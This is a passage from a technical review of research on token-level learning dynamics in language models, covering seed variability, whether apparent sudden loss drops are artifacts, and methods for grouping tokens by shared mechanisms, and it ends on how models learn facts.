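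The models they used come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which provides ten seeds for each of the five sizes. The seed changes the network's starting parameters and how the training text is shuffled and packed into sequences. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was very similar across seeds, but individual answers varied more. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's $\kappa$ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, two seeds give the same answer to about 63% of questions, compared with 25% by chance.

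Two of the 410m runs, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes, in which the training loss jumps and then recovers. A spike can create false drops in many tokens at once, because their losses fall again as the run recovers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the final predictions of these two seeds were unusually far from those of the others. Checks for sudden drops that use the 410m runs should probably exclude both seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 among their five seeds, which may have inflated their estimate of how much runs of that size normally disagree.

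### Do the drops reappear with other seeds?

Replication is the best answer to the objection that the drops are noise. If the noise is independent between runs, requiring a 2-bit drop to appear in a second pair of models reduces the expected number of false drops from 23,000 to about 55.

Michaud checked this in *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* by comparing different seeds of Pythia-160m. Many apparent drops reflected partial progress that depended on the seed, while some held across all seeds. So some sudden drops are real, but a single series of models exaggerates how common they are, since a token can seem to be on a plateau at 160m just because that run was unlucky.

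Wang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different seeds and found that the same token's loss fell at a similar time and in a similar way in each run. They conclude that the timing depends mainly on the token rather than on noise in training. They say *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* also found that the curves of individual tokens were reproducible across runs.

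But Wang and colleagues show this only for a few representative tokens. They don't report how many of the million tokens have a similar learning time in all three runs, or how much the learning times typically differ. Good examples would be easy to find even if only 60% of drops recurred within a few thousand steps in the other runs.

For their arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues ranked the same 5,955 test examples by learning time in two runs, one in which all expression lengths were equally common and one with mostly short expressions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. This is impressive given how different the training mixtures were, but an example's position still typically differed by almost 900 places. If we sorted the examples into three equal groups, kept the groups in the same order in both runs and shuffled the examples within each group, the correlation would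 be 0.89. So the result could mostly reflect short expressions being easier than long ones. Wang and colleagues describe the order as stable globally but variable locally, especially for examples learned late.

People who have only one run per size can also make a rough check by counting the tokens whose loss rises by 2 bits between the same two models. Symmetric noise produces as many false rises as false drops, so this count estimates the number of false drops. It will tend to be too high, because some of the rises will be real, as in the earlier example of a misquoted line. If there are ten times as many 2-bit drops as 2-bit rises, noise can't account for most of the drops.

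### Drops created by a logarithmic axis

Even without any noise, a logarithmic axis can make gradual learning look like a step, as we saw with exponential decay. If a token's excess loss decays as $e^{-t/T}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps and $T$ sets the speed, it has completed 10% of its fall at $t = T\ln(10/9)$ and 90% at $t = T\ln 10$. This gives the factor of 22 that we met earlier:

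$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(10/9)} \approx 22.$$

$T$ cancels out, so slower learning moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. How sudden the drop looks depends on how much of the axis we show. A factor of 22 takes up about a quarter of a plot that runs from step 1 to step 143,000, with a long flat stretch on either side. Plotted against model size for the eight main Pythia models, the same shape would take up nearly half the axis and look gradual.

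The illusion disappears on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the decay can still be recognized because it is asymmetrical, while a sigmoid is symmetrical. Reaching 50% of the fall takes 6.6 times as much training as reaching 10%, but reaching 90% takes only 3.3 times as much as reaching 50%, so the curve bends down slowly and levels off more sharply.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for abrupt changes on a linear axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 epochs (passes through the training text). At intervals they had the model generate text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. They report a transition around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5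 characters along an S-shaped curve, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. For example, the model produced "y" and "yo" less often and "you" much more often.

The training and validation losses showed no such transition, so the study does not directly support sudden drops in loss. The abrupt changes could come from how the researchers generated and scored the text. Their default method always picked the most probable next character. If the model gives "o" a 40% chance after "y" and a space 41%, a tiny improvement can switch the output from a space to "o" every time. A long word is also correct only if every character is correct.

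Hong and Hong consider it important that several statistics changed together, but some of these are closely related. For example, they divide the variance of the number of correct words in a 21-word window by the mean, and do the same for incorrect words. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and then fell, while the ratio for incorrect words rose toward 1. They interpret this as a change in how regularly the model uses words, but both ratios would also change in these directions if the model got more words right without using them more regularly. If each word is independently correct with probability $q$, the number of correct words has mean $21q$ and variance $21q(1-q)$, so the ratio is $1-q$ for correct words and $q$ for incorrect ones.

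The timing is also less precise than the range of epochs 230 to 250 suggests. The number of different correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400, and Hong and Hong describe the word frequencies at epoch 350 as part of the transition. Their results show that generated text can change quickly on a linear axis in a very small model, but they are a better illustration of how much the metric matters than of a sudden change in what the model knows.

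### Drops created by the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many emergent abilities are products of the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer is $K$ tokens long, and the model has the same probability $p$ of getting each token right. If the score gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is about $p^K$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $K(1-p)$, which changes in proportion to $p$. For an answer of ten tokens:

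| Probability of each right token | Loss per token (bits) | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.51 | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 | 35% |
| 98% | 0.03 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model improves a lot between the first two rows, but the share of perfect answers hardly changes. With only a few hundred test questions, a share of 0.1% would probably be recorded as zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

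Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3 models' accuracy on whole arithmetic answers rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell much more smoothly. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities they examined in BIG-bench involved just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. They also created apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a sufficiently strict metric.

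This is a strong argument against inferring a sudden change inside a model from a sudden jump in accuracy. It is much weaker against a sudden drop in per-token loss, because that loss covers a single token and changes whenever the token's probability changes.

The loss does still bend the underlying quantity to some extent. Let the margin $m$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the right token, $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss in nats is

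$$\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Suppose the margin grows by the same amount at every stage:

| Margin | Probability | Loss (nats) | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 6.00 | |
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 1.98 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 1.89 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

If the margin grows steadily, the token's probability stays low, rises rapidly and then levels off, so a plot of probability would show a sudden improvement. The loss falls almost steadily from the start and then flattens as the probability approaches 100%. A steadily growing margin therefore explains why the loss levels off at the end of a drop, but not why it plateaus beforehand.

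However, a logarithmic axis can create the missing plateau. If the margin grows in proportion to training steps and we plot the loss against the logarithm of steps, the curve is flat, then falls, then flattens again. Reaching 90% of the fall always takes between 9 and 22 times as many steps as reaching 10%. The ratio is close to 9 for a token that starts out very improbable, because its loss falls almost linearly with steps. It approaches 22 for a token that the model already predicts well, because its remaining loss decays exponentially. So if a token's loss takes 15 times as many steps to reach 90% of its fall as to reach 10%, steady progress could explain it. A ratio of 2 would need another explanation, and so would a clear plateau on a linear axis.

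Such a plateau means the margin isn't changing, but the model may still be learning. Two changes could cancel out. For example, a model might learn that the next word is the name of a French city, which favors "Paris", while also learning a common phrase that favors "Lyon". Or it might be making progress that doesn't affect the margin yet.

### Hidden progress beneath a flat loss

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can make steady progress while its loss stays flat. The network was trained on sparse parity, a task in which only a few bits of the input matter. During the long plateau, it gradually moved toward the right bits rather than searching blindly until it stumbled on them.

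Each training update follows the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. Barak and colleagues proved that, for suitable starting parameters, the gradient differs slightly between the bits that determine the parity and the others. No single update makes much difference, but many of them gradually strengthen the network's response to the relevant bits. The predictions don't improve until this response is strong enough for the network to compute the parity. The researchers found continual progress during the plateau when they measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

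The solvable model of Nam and colleagues makes a similar point with a formula. Let $r$ be the strength of a skill as a fraction of its final value. Rearranging their S-shaped learning curve gives

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = c + 2\eta\,p_k S\,T,$$

where $c$ depends on the starting strength. The right-hand side grows at a constant rate with training time $T$. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% of full strength takes about as long as going from 1% to 10%, although the earlier increase has almost no effect on the loss. The learning curve has a plateau and a fairly sudden drop, but there is no moment when the learning process itself changes.

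A sudden change in behavior can therefore come from a gradual change in the network. The drop in loss is still real, since the model does start predicting the token much better within a narrow range of training. But the possibility of gradual change weakens the case for the quantization model's assumption that a network has either learned a quantum or hasn't, because a quantum could be partly built for most of the training run.

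It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary text. In most text, partial knowledge helps right away, unlike in parity problems, where it is useless. We should therefore expect long, completely flat plateaus to be less common in text, and to occur mainly where several pieces of knowledge are useful only together.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech and the names of people and places from language models' internal representations. Both the probes and the models' accuracy on the easier multiple-choice tests began to improve around step 1,000, and the probes improved rapidly until about step 10,000. If the models had been building up this information long before they could use it, the probes should have improved first, so the result is some evidence against such a hidden buildup. But the scores are averages over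 whole tasks at a few widely spaced checkpoints, so they could easily miss hidden progress on a particular token.

### Two clusters or one spread?

Many of these problems come from judging suddenness by a curve's shape along an axis. Training many seeds at the same scale avoids this. If a token depends on one thing that a network either learns or doesn't, its losses across seeds should form two clusters, with few in between.

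Zhao and colleagues found such clusters in several tasks. In one, they trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some seeds did well on the longer numbers, others failed, and few scored in between. As the models got larger, average accuracy and the share of successful seeds rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

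This explains how one run per size can show a sudden jump at an arbitrary size. If the run at one size fails and the run at the next succeeds, accuracy rises sharply between them, even if the chance of success only rose from 40% to 50%. With other seeds, the jump could come earlier or later. No seed succeeded below a minimum size, which was three layers when the researchers varied depth and two attention heads per layer when they varied width. At these sizes, the results split into two clusters immediately instead of spreading out gradually first.

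Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the clusters were a product of all-or-nothing scoring. They took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged these values over the test problems. The results still formed clusters. This metric is continuous, so Schaeffer and colleagues' argument can't explain the gap between the clusters.

Their experiment with real language models used Qwen2.5-0.5B, Alibaba's half-billion-parameter model. Training it from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset only its last attention layer and its output layer, with a different seed each time. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 5% MMLU questions, most seeds scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group of seeds still failed and another scored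 at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, every seed scored around 25% or higher. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with only 10%.

At 10%, the distribution of the smaller model's MMLU losses also had more than one peak. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave $p < 0.001$. This is better evidence of discreteness than a steep scaling curve, but the seeds shared most of a pretrained network, and the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. The result doesn't show that ordinary facts or words behave the same way.

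The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single, smooth peak. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that clustering is specific to emergent tasks. But we would expect a single peak in the average loss even if the losses on every token formed two clusters across seeds. Each seed would learn some tokens and miss others, and over millions of tokens these differences would mostly cancel out. Testing for clusters therefore requires the losses on individual tokens.

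Two tokens can have the same average loss across ten seeds, say 3.65 bits, but very different distributions. The loss on one might be 0.3 bits in five seeds and 7 bits in the other five, while the loss on the other ranges fairly evenly from 2 to 5.3 bits. The two clusters suggest that each run has either learned something specific or hasn't. A drop that fails to reappear with another seed therefore isn't necessarily noise, because it could reflect a real, discrete piece of knowledge that only half of the runs acquire. Averaging the seeds would hide this, since the mean would fall gradually as the share of runs with that knowledge rose.

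Two clusters of losses across seeds are evidence that learning is discrete, but a single spread is compatible with either discrete or continuous learning. Suppose a token starts at 7 bits and depends on ten separate pieces of knowledge, each of which lowers its loss by 0.7 bits. If each seed has an even chance of having learned each piece, about two-thirds of the seeds will have learned four, five or six of them, giving losses between 2.8 and 4.2 bits. A little noise would blur the separate levels into one peak, even though each piece is either learned completely or not at all.

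Two clusters don't prove that the piece is indivisible either. For example, the seeds might learn a token at times spread evenly between steps 90,000 and 110,000, with each drop continuous but lasting only 2,000 steps. At step 100,000, only about a tenth of the seeds would be partway through the drop, and the rest would be on the plateau before or after it. This explanation is less likely if the models being compared were trained until they stopped improving.

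The PolyPythias runs suit this test because they include 70m, 160m and 410m, the three sizes in Michaud's filter. Ten seeds are too few for a reliable dip test on one token. But researchers could take thousands of tokens with apparent drops and count how often the ten losses at 160m leave a wide gap in the middle. They could then compare this with how often such gaps appear in losses simulated from a distribution with a single peak. Michaud found partial progress in some 160m seeds, which suggests that, for many tokens, some losses will fall in the middle.

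## Which tokens are learned together, and can a smooth curve hide a sudden change?

If a token's loss drops because the model has learned one specific thing, other tokens that depend on it should improve at the same time. One way to look for them is to group tokens with similar loss curves, as Wang and colleagues did when they sorted tokens by learning time, but similar timing is weak evidence of a shared cause. A model learns many things around step 20,000, so unrelated tokens will drop together. In Wang and colleagues' fits, learning time also explained little of the variation in the drops' size and sharpness.

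Two tokens can also depend on the same piece of knowledge but have different curves, because one of them depends on other things too. Comparing their curves would miss this connection, so several teams have tried to group tokens by which parts of the network predict them.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues proposed a method called quanta discovery from gradients. If a network uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, changing those parts should affect both losses in similar ways. The gradients of the two losses, which have one entry per parameter, should therefore point in similar directions. The method has five steps:

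1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each token. Michaud and colleagues left out the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization layers.
2. Divide each gradient by its length to get $\hat g_i$, so that only its direction matters.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity $c_{ij} = \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j$ for every pair of tokens. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
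4. Convert it to an angular affinity, $1 - \arccos(c_{ij})/\pi$, which runs from 0 to 1. Perpendicular gradients get 0.5.
5. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the affinities as the strengths of links between tokens, and divides the tokens into a chosen number of groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

Michaud and colleagues used the smallest of their Pythia models and 10,000 tokens on which its loss was under 0.1 nats (a probability above 90%). They chose confident predictions because the model must have some mechanism for making them, and because such tokens seemed more likely to depend on a single quantum. They also left out tokens that the model could copy from an earlier occurrence of the same three-token sequence; these were very common and hard to group. Comparing all 50 million pairs took a few hours on an A100.

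With 400 clusters, or 25 tokens per cluster on average, many clusters were coherent but some weren't. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason each time. One more abstract cluster contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Another contained line breaks in text with lines of limited length. Michaud and colleagues also tried a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, where one cluster was the word "time" after "Once upon a" and another contained nouns that had already appeared in the story.

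These clusters come from a single finished model, so the method can suggest that tokens share a mechanism but doesn't test whether the model learned them together. A simple check would be whether the losses in each cluster drop at the same Pythia checkpoints.

The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably unrealistic, since they think most tokens are polygenic. Choosing only confident predictions reduces the problem, but it leaves out the tokens that make up most of the mean loss. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) removes the restriction by approximating each normalized gradient as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, called atoms:

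$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, d_j.$$

Most of the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero, so each gradient uses only a few of the atoms $d_j$, and two gradients can share one atom and differ in the rest. The method works on whole documents, but applying it to single tokens would be a natural way to look for polygenic tokens.

### Do cluster sizes follow the predicted power law?

If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should reflect how often the model uses each quantum. With Pythia's exponent of $\alpha = 0.083$, the quantization model predicts that cluster size plotted against rank on logarithmic axes will have a slope of $-(\alpha+1)$, or about −1.08.

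Because the right number of clusters is unknown, Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and measured the slope of the outer envelope of the resulting curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. They found a slope of −1.24 and estimated its uncertainty as at least 0.2, so it is compatible with the prediction.

A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with very different rates of scaling, because it means that $\alpha$ is between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the excess loss takes over 30 million times as many parameters if $\alpha$ is 0.04, but about 5 times as many if it is 0.44.

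The clustering also produced too shallow a slope on the parity task, about −1.1, when the true slope was −1.4. Michaud and colleagues knew the true slope because they had chosen the frequencies themselves. If the method makes slopes too shallow in language as well, the true slope there is steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction. The sample also leaves out copied tokens and uncertain predictions, so it isn't representative of ordinary text. The cluster sizes are therefore very weak evidence for a power law in use frequencies.

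### Splitting a token's loss by direction

A polygenic token's loss could fall smoothly even if the model learned each piece suddenly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to find such sudden changes by splitting up the loss on each token with a method they called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

We can think of a model's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Training moves the point. For a small movement from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the change in a token's loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the movement, which we can split along a set of perpendicular directions $b$:

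$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla \ell(\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is how strongly this token's loss responds to movement in direction $b$, and the second is how far the model moved in that direction. POLCA also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but this makes little difference. For each token and direction, adding up the direction's contributions from the start of training gives a curve called the projected loss.

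Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature. At regular intervals during training, they added the leading direction perpendicular to all those already chosen. They then discarded directions along which the mean projected loss rose over the whole run, since these mostly reflected the model moving back and forth.

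Finally, they grouped tokens with similar projected-loss curves using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. They clustered each direction separately, so a token could belong to a different group for each direction and was no longer limited to one cluster.

However, the method itself produces some of the shared timing within these groups, because the distance the model moves in a direction is the same for every token. If the model suddenly moves a long way along $b$ at step 3,000, the projected loss of every token whose loss responds to $b$ will change suddenly at that step. The shared timing therefore isn't independent evidence that the tokens need the same skill, and we have to look at what the tokens have in common.

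### How a sudden change can disappear from a token's curve

Suppose a model moves along only two directions, A and B. The loss on token 1 responds equally to both, and the loss on token 2 responds only to A. These numbers are invented:

| Training step | Token 1: change from A (bits) | Token 1: change from B (bits) | Token 1: loss | Token 2: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −1 | 7 | 8 |
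| 2,000 | 0 | −2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3,000 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4,000 | −3 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5,000 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| 6,000 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 5 |

Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, movement along A lowers the loss on token 1 by 3 bits, and movement along B raises it by 2 bits. The loss therefore falls by 1 bit, as it does in every other interval, so the curve is straight despite the sudden gain along A.

But we could instead split the improvement between direction C, which points halfway between A and B, and direction D, which is perpendicular to C. Movement along D lowers token 1's loss through A as much as it raises it through B, or the reverse, so D contributes nothing. All of the improvement comes from C, at a steady 1 bit per interval. This split is just as correct as the first one, and it contains no sudden change.

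We can use token 2 to help choose between them. Its total loss drops by 3 bits at step 3,000 whichever directions we use, so something relevant to A did change suddenly. Evidence of a hidden sudden change in one token's loss is therefore much more convincing if the total loss on other tokens drops at the same step.

Sudden changes can also be hidden without cancelling, when several of them add up to a smoother curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues illustrate this with two S-shaped drops at different times, but two drops can't hide much. Two equal sigmoids merge into a single fall only when their centers are less than about 0.6 widths apart (measuring width from 10% to 90% of the drop), and the merged fall is then at most 28% wider than each drop. Ten equal drops spaced one width apart add up to an almost straight fall eight times as wide as each drop. So if a token's loss falls very gradually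 and nothing cancels, it must depend on many sudden changes or on changes that aren't sudden.

### What POLCA found in arithmetic

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a transformer with about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits, using 50 directions. A model needs to learn to produce each digit of the answer and when to carry a 1 from the column to the right.

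Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but didn't separate digits that receive a carry from those that don't. In the best cluster, 51% of the tokens had a carry, which is about chance, since roughly half of all tens and hundreds digits receive one if the digits being added are random. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best cluster had a carry.

They also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", whose curves bend most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the mean loss has leveled off. The table includes versions of POLCA that use other directions and an older method, Loss Change Allocation, that splits the loss by individual parameter.

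| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by parameter | 79% | 2% |
| Random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Hessian directions, checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30% |
| Hessian directions, as in POLCA | 97% | 36% |

POLCA clearly finds a group of tokens that share a real property not visible in their ordinary loss curves. Surprisingly, random directions reach 90%, so most of the advantage over ordinary loss curves comes from splitting the loss at all, and much less from choosing good directions. Part of the advantage may also come from having more attempts, since each figure is the best result over all clusters, and 50 directions produce many more clusters than one set of loss curves.

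By contrast, whether we find late breakthroughs depends heavily on which directions we use, as we would expect from the two-direction example. This makes it harder to tell whether the suddenness comes from the skill or from the coordinates.

The definition of a hidden breakthrough is also too broad. Every curve has a sharpest bend, and the measure records when it occurs but not how large it is. In a run of 10,000 steps, a nearly flat curve with small random fluctuations would probably bend most sharply after step 1,000 and count as a breakthrough. The low score for random directions shows that late bends aren't inevitable, but a better measure would also require a minimum drop size and a maximum width, like the sigmoid rule described earlier.

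### Clusters that move in opposite directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and analyzed 12,600 tokens. They kept 26 of their 30 original directions, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow punctuation. One cluster consisted mainly of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was falling smoothly. Clusters of ordinary loss curves had sudden changes only very early in training.

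Along another direction, the loss changed in nearly opposite ways for two clusters. One contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other contained similar phrases that aren't appositives, such as the second item in "Paris, the Alps and Provence". A change that makes the model expect an appositive after a comma will lower the loss on the first kind of phrase and raise it on the second. The two effects partly cancel in the average over all tokens, although the falls were generally larger than the rises.

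Such conflicts may be very common. Before clustering, the researchers removed the tokens whose projected loss increased along each direction, on average 53% of the English tokens and 47% of the arithmetic tokens. Removing them makes sense when looking for what a direction helps the model learn, but it also discards much of the evidence about cancellation.

The English results are weaker than the arithmetic ones because nobody knows the correct groups. The researchers based the labels on parts of speech, then refined them by hand using the ten examples nearest the middle of each cluster. A label had to account for at least 70% of its cluster, but many tokens follow a comma or a preposition in any case. We would need to know how often equally simple labels fit random groups of tokens.

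The models were also very small. POLCA requires frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy Hessian calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models will need directions that take less compute to find. Random directions would take the least, but almost none of the late breakthroughs showed up along them. The researchers also point out that a single Hessian direction might mix several concepts.

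### Grouping tokens by their response to perturbations

Another way to find tokens with a shared mechanism is to disturb the network slightly and see which losses change together. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a measure of this called per-token susceptibility. It involves sampling many slightly altered versions of a trained model, favoring those whose mean loss stays low. For one component $C$, usually an attention head (a part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens), the susceptibility of a token is

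$$\chi^C = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell - L\big].$$

$\phi_C$ is the change in mean loss caused by altering that component, and $\ell - L$ is the difference between the token's loss and the mean loss. A negative value suggests that the component helps predict the token, since changes that damage the component raise this token's loss more than most. A positive value suggests that the component makes the token harder to predict. Each token's values, one per attention head, form a profile, and tokens with similar profiles probably rely on similar parts of the network.

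These profiles can show groups forming during training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked them in a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. At step 900, the profiles of different token types barely differed. Between steps 900 and 9,000, the profiles of word beginnings, word endings and other types diverged rapidly, and some spaces and line breaks formed a separate group. The overall arrangement was similar across four training runs with different seeds, which is better evidence of stability than most clustering studies provide. But the researchers defined the eight token types in advance, and each type is so broad that it must involve many separate pieces of knowledge.

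Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for much finer groups. They calculated profiles for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and linked each token to those with the most similar profiles. They found 510 clusters of tokens with many links inside the cluster and few leading out of it. Most clusters in a random sample of 30 had a single theme that described over 90% of their tokens.

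The clusters often separated identical tokens with different functions. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication was in a different cluster from one used to format text, and closing quotation marks were separate from opening ones. Different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, could also share a cluster. One cluster contained line breaks in text with lines of limited length, a group that Michaud and colleagues also found using a quite different method. This agreement makes the group less likely to be a product of either method.

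Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found matches for 50.8% of the clusters among features from a different model, Pythia-70M. They warn against reading too much into this figure, because a token can activate several features but belong to only one cluster.

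The number of clusters can't be the number of quanta. Gordon and colleagues found only 241 to 358 clusters when they applied the method to larger Pythia models, although a larger model should have learned more quanta. The original 510 groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the larger models hadn't lost these patterns. They suggest that profiles are harder to estimate in larger models and that more overlapping patterns make clusters harder to tell apart. If so, the method becomes less able to separate quanta as models learn more of them.

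### Allowing several units for each prediction

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combined grouping and timing in one analysis. They first used 32 artificial tasks to show what a token with two causes might look like. Each answer depended on two parities, one private to the task and one shared by eight tasks. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1, so a network that has learned only one parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1. Its loss should therefore fall from 0.81 bits to 0.5 when it learns the first parity, and to 0 when it learns the second.

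In the example shown, the network learned the private parity at about step 750, which brought the loss down to the 0.5-bit plateau. The loss stayed there for over 10,000 steps before falling to nearly 0. This task belongs to two groups, one for each drop, so a method that assigns each task to only one group would misdescribe it.

To look for such units in a less artificial setting, they trained a small transformer to write numbers in English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each predicted word $e$ and training interval $t$, they estimated how much the training update lowered the loss on that word through each layer. They then approximated these values by

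$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t).$$

For each unit $q$, $a_q(e)$ is 1 if prediction $e$ uses the unit and 0 if it doesn't, and the curve $\rho_q(t)$ describes when training improved the unit. A prediction can use any number of units. The researchers kept adding units to each layer until the next one would explain less than 3% of the variation, which gave 13 units in total. Three of them developed almost entirely in the first recorded interval, and most of the rest developed in separate periods between about steps 250 and 1,500. The method doesn't force the curves to be sudden, so their timing is some evidence for discrete learning.

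The assumption that a prediction uses a unit either fully or not at all fits the data less well. The 13 units explained 45% to 53% of the variation on held-out predictions, depending on the layer. A decomposition with the same number of components but no such restriction explained 75% to 79%. Some of this gap arises because the units can only lower the loss, while updates that raised the loss on a prediction made up about a fifth of the total effect. The rest suggests that predictions use units to different degrees.

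The number of units also depends on the 3% cutoff, and a finer analysis of the same run used 22 units. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested the method on ordinary text, and they don't know whether another training run would produce the same units.

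## When does a language model come to know a fact?

Facts seem like the best candidates for quanta. We usually say that a person either knows the capital of Australia or doesn't, and the same might be true of language models. To test this, we need a token whose loss depends on whether the model knows the fact.

### Which token carries the fact?

In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model's prediction of the last word shows whether it knows the fact. If the tokenizer splits that word into "Can" and "berra", only the prediction of "Can" shows this, because a model that has already seen "Can" can finish the word without knowing anything about capitals.

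Even on the right token, much of the loss has nothing to do with the fact. These probabilities are invented:

| What the model can work out | Probability of "Canberra" | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common the word is | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 |
| The next word is a place | 1 in 2,000 | 11.0 |
| It is one of eight large Australian cities | 1 in 8 | 3.0 |
| It is Canberra | 95% | 0.07 |

The loss falls by 16.5 bits, but only the last 2.9 bits come from knowing which city is the capital. A sudden drop from 11 bits to 3 would be real learning, but the model still couldn't tell whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney. We can isolate the fact by comparing the probabilities of those two answers.

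A model may memorize a sentence without knowing the fact it states. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) defines knowledge as information that doesn't depend on the wording in which the model encountered it. Remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is only memorization. We can test for knowledge with a paraphrase the model hasn't seen, such as "France's seat of government is the city of".

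The wording of a question affects how accurately even fairly large models answer it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia-12B on questions that referred to the same things by different names. Accuracy was higher when the training text mentioned the thing often, and also when it used that particular name often.

Reversing the question is a harder test of whether a model knows a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on "A is B" didn't teach it "B is A". So the loss on "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" might drop long before the loss on "Australia" after "Canberra is the capital of". The paper also reports that models learn to recall a fact and to recognize it at different points in training. A fact therefore corresponds to many tokens, whose losses may drop at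 different times.

### Why there might be a threshold

The argument for a threshold starts from models' limited storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them on synthetic biographies of up to 20 million people. They chose details such as birth dates and employers at random, so they could calculate how many bits the biographies contained. GPT-2 style models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. One person's details take about 48 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly four million people.

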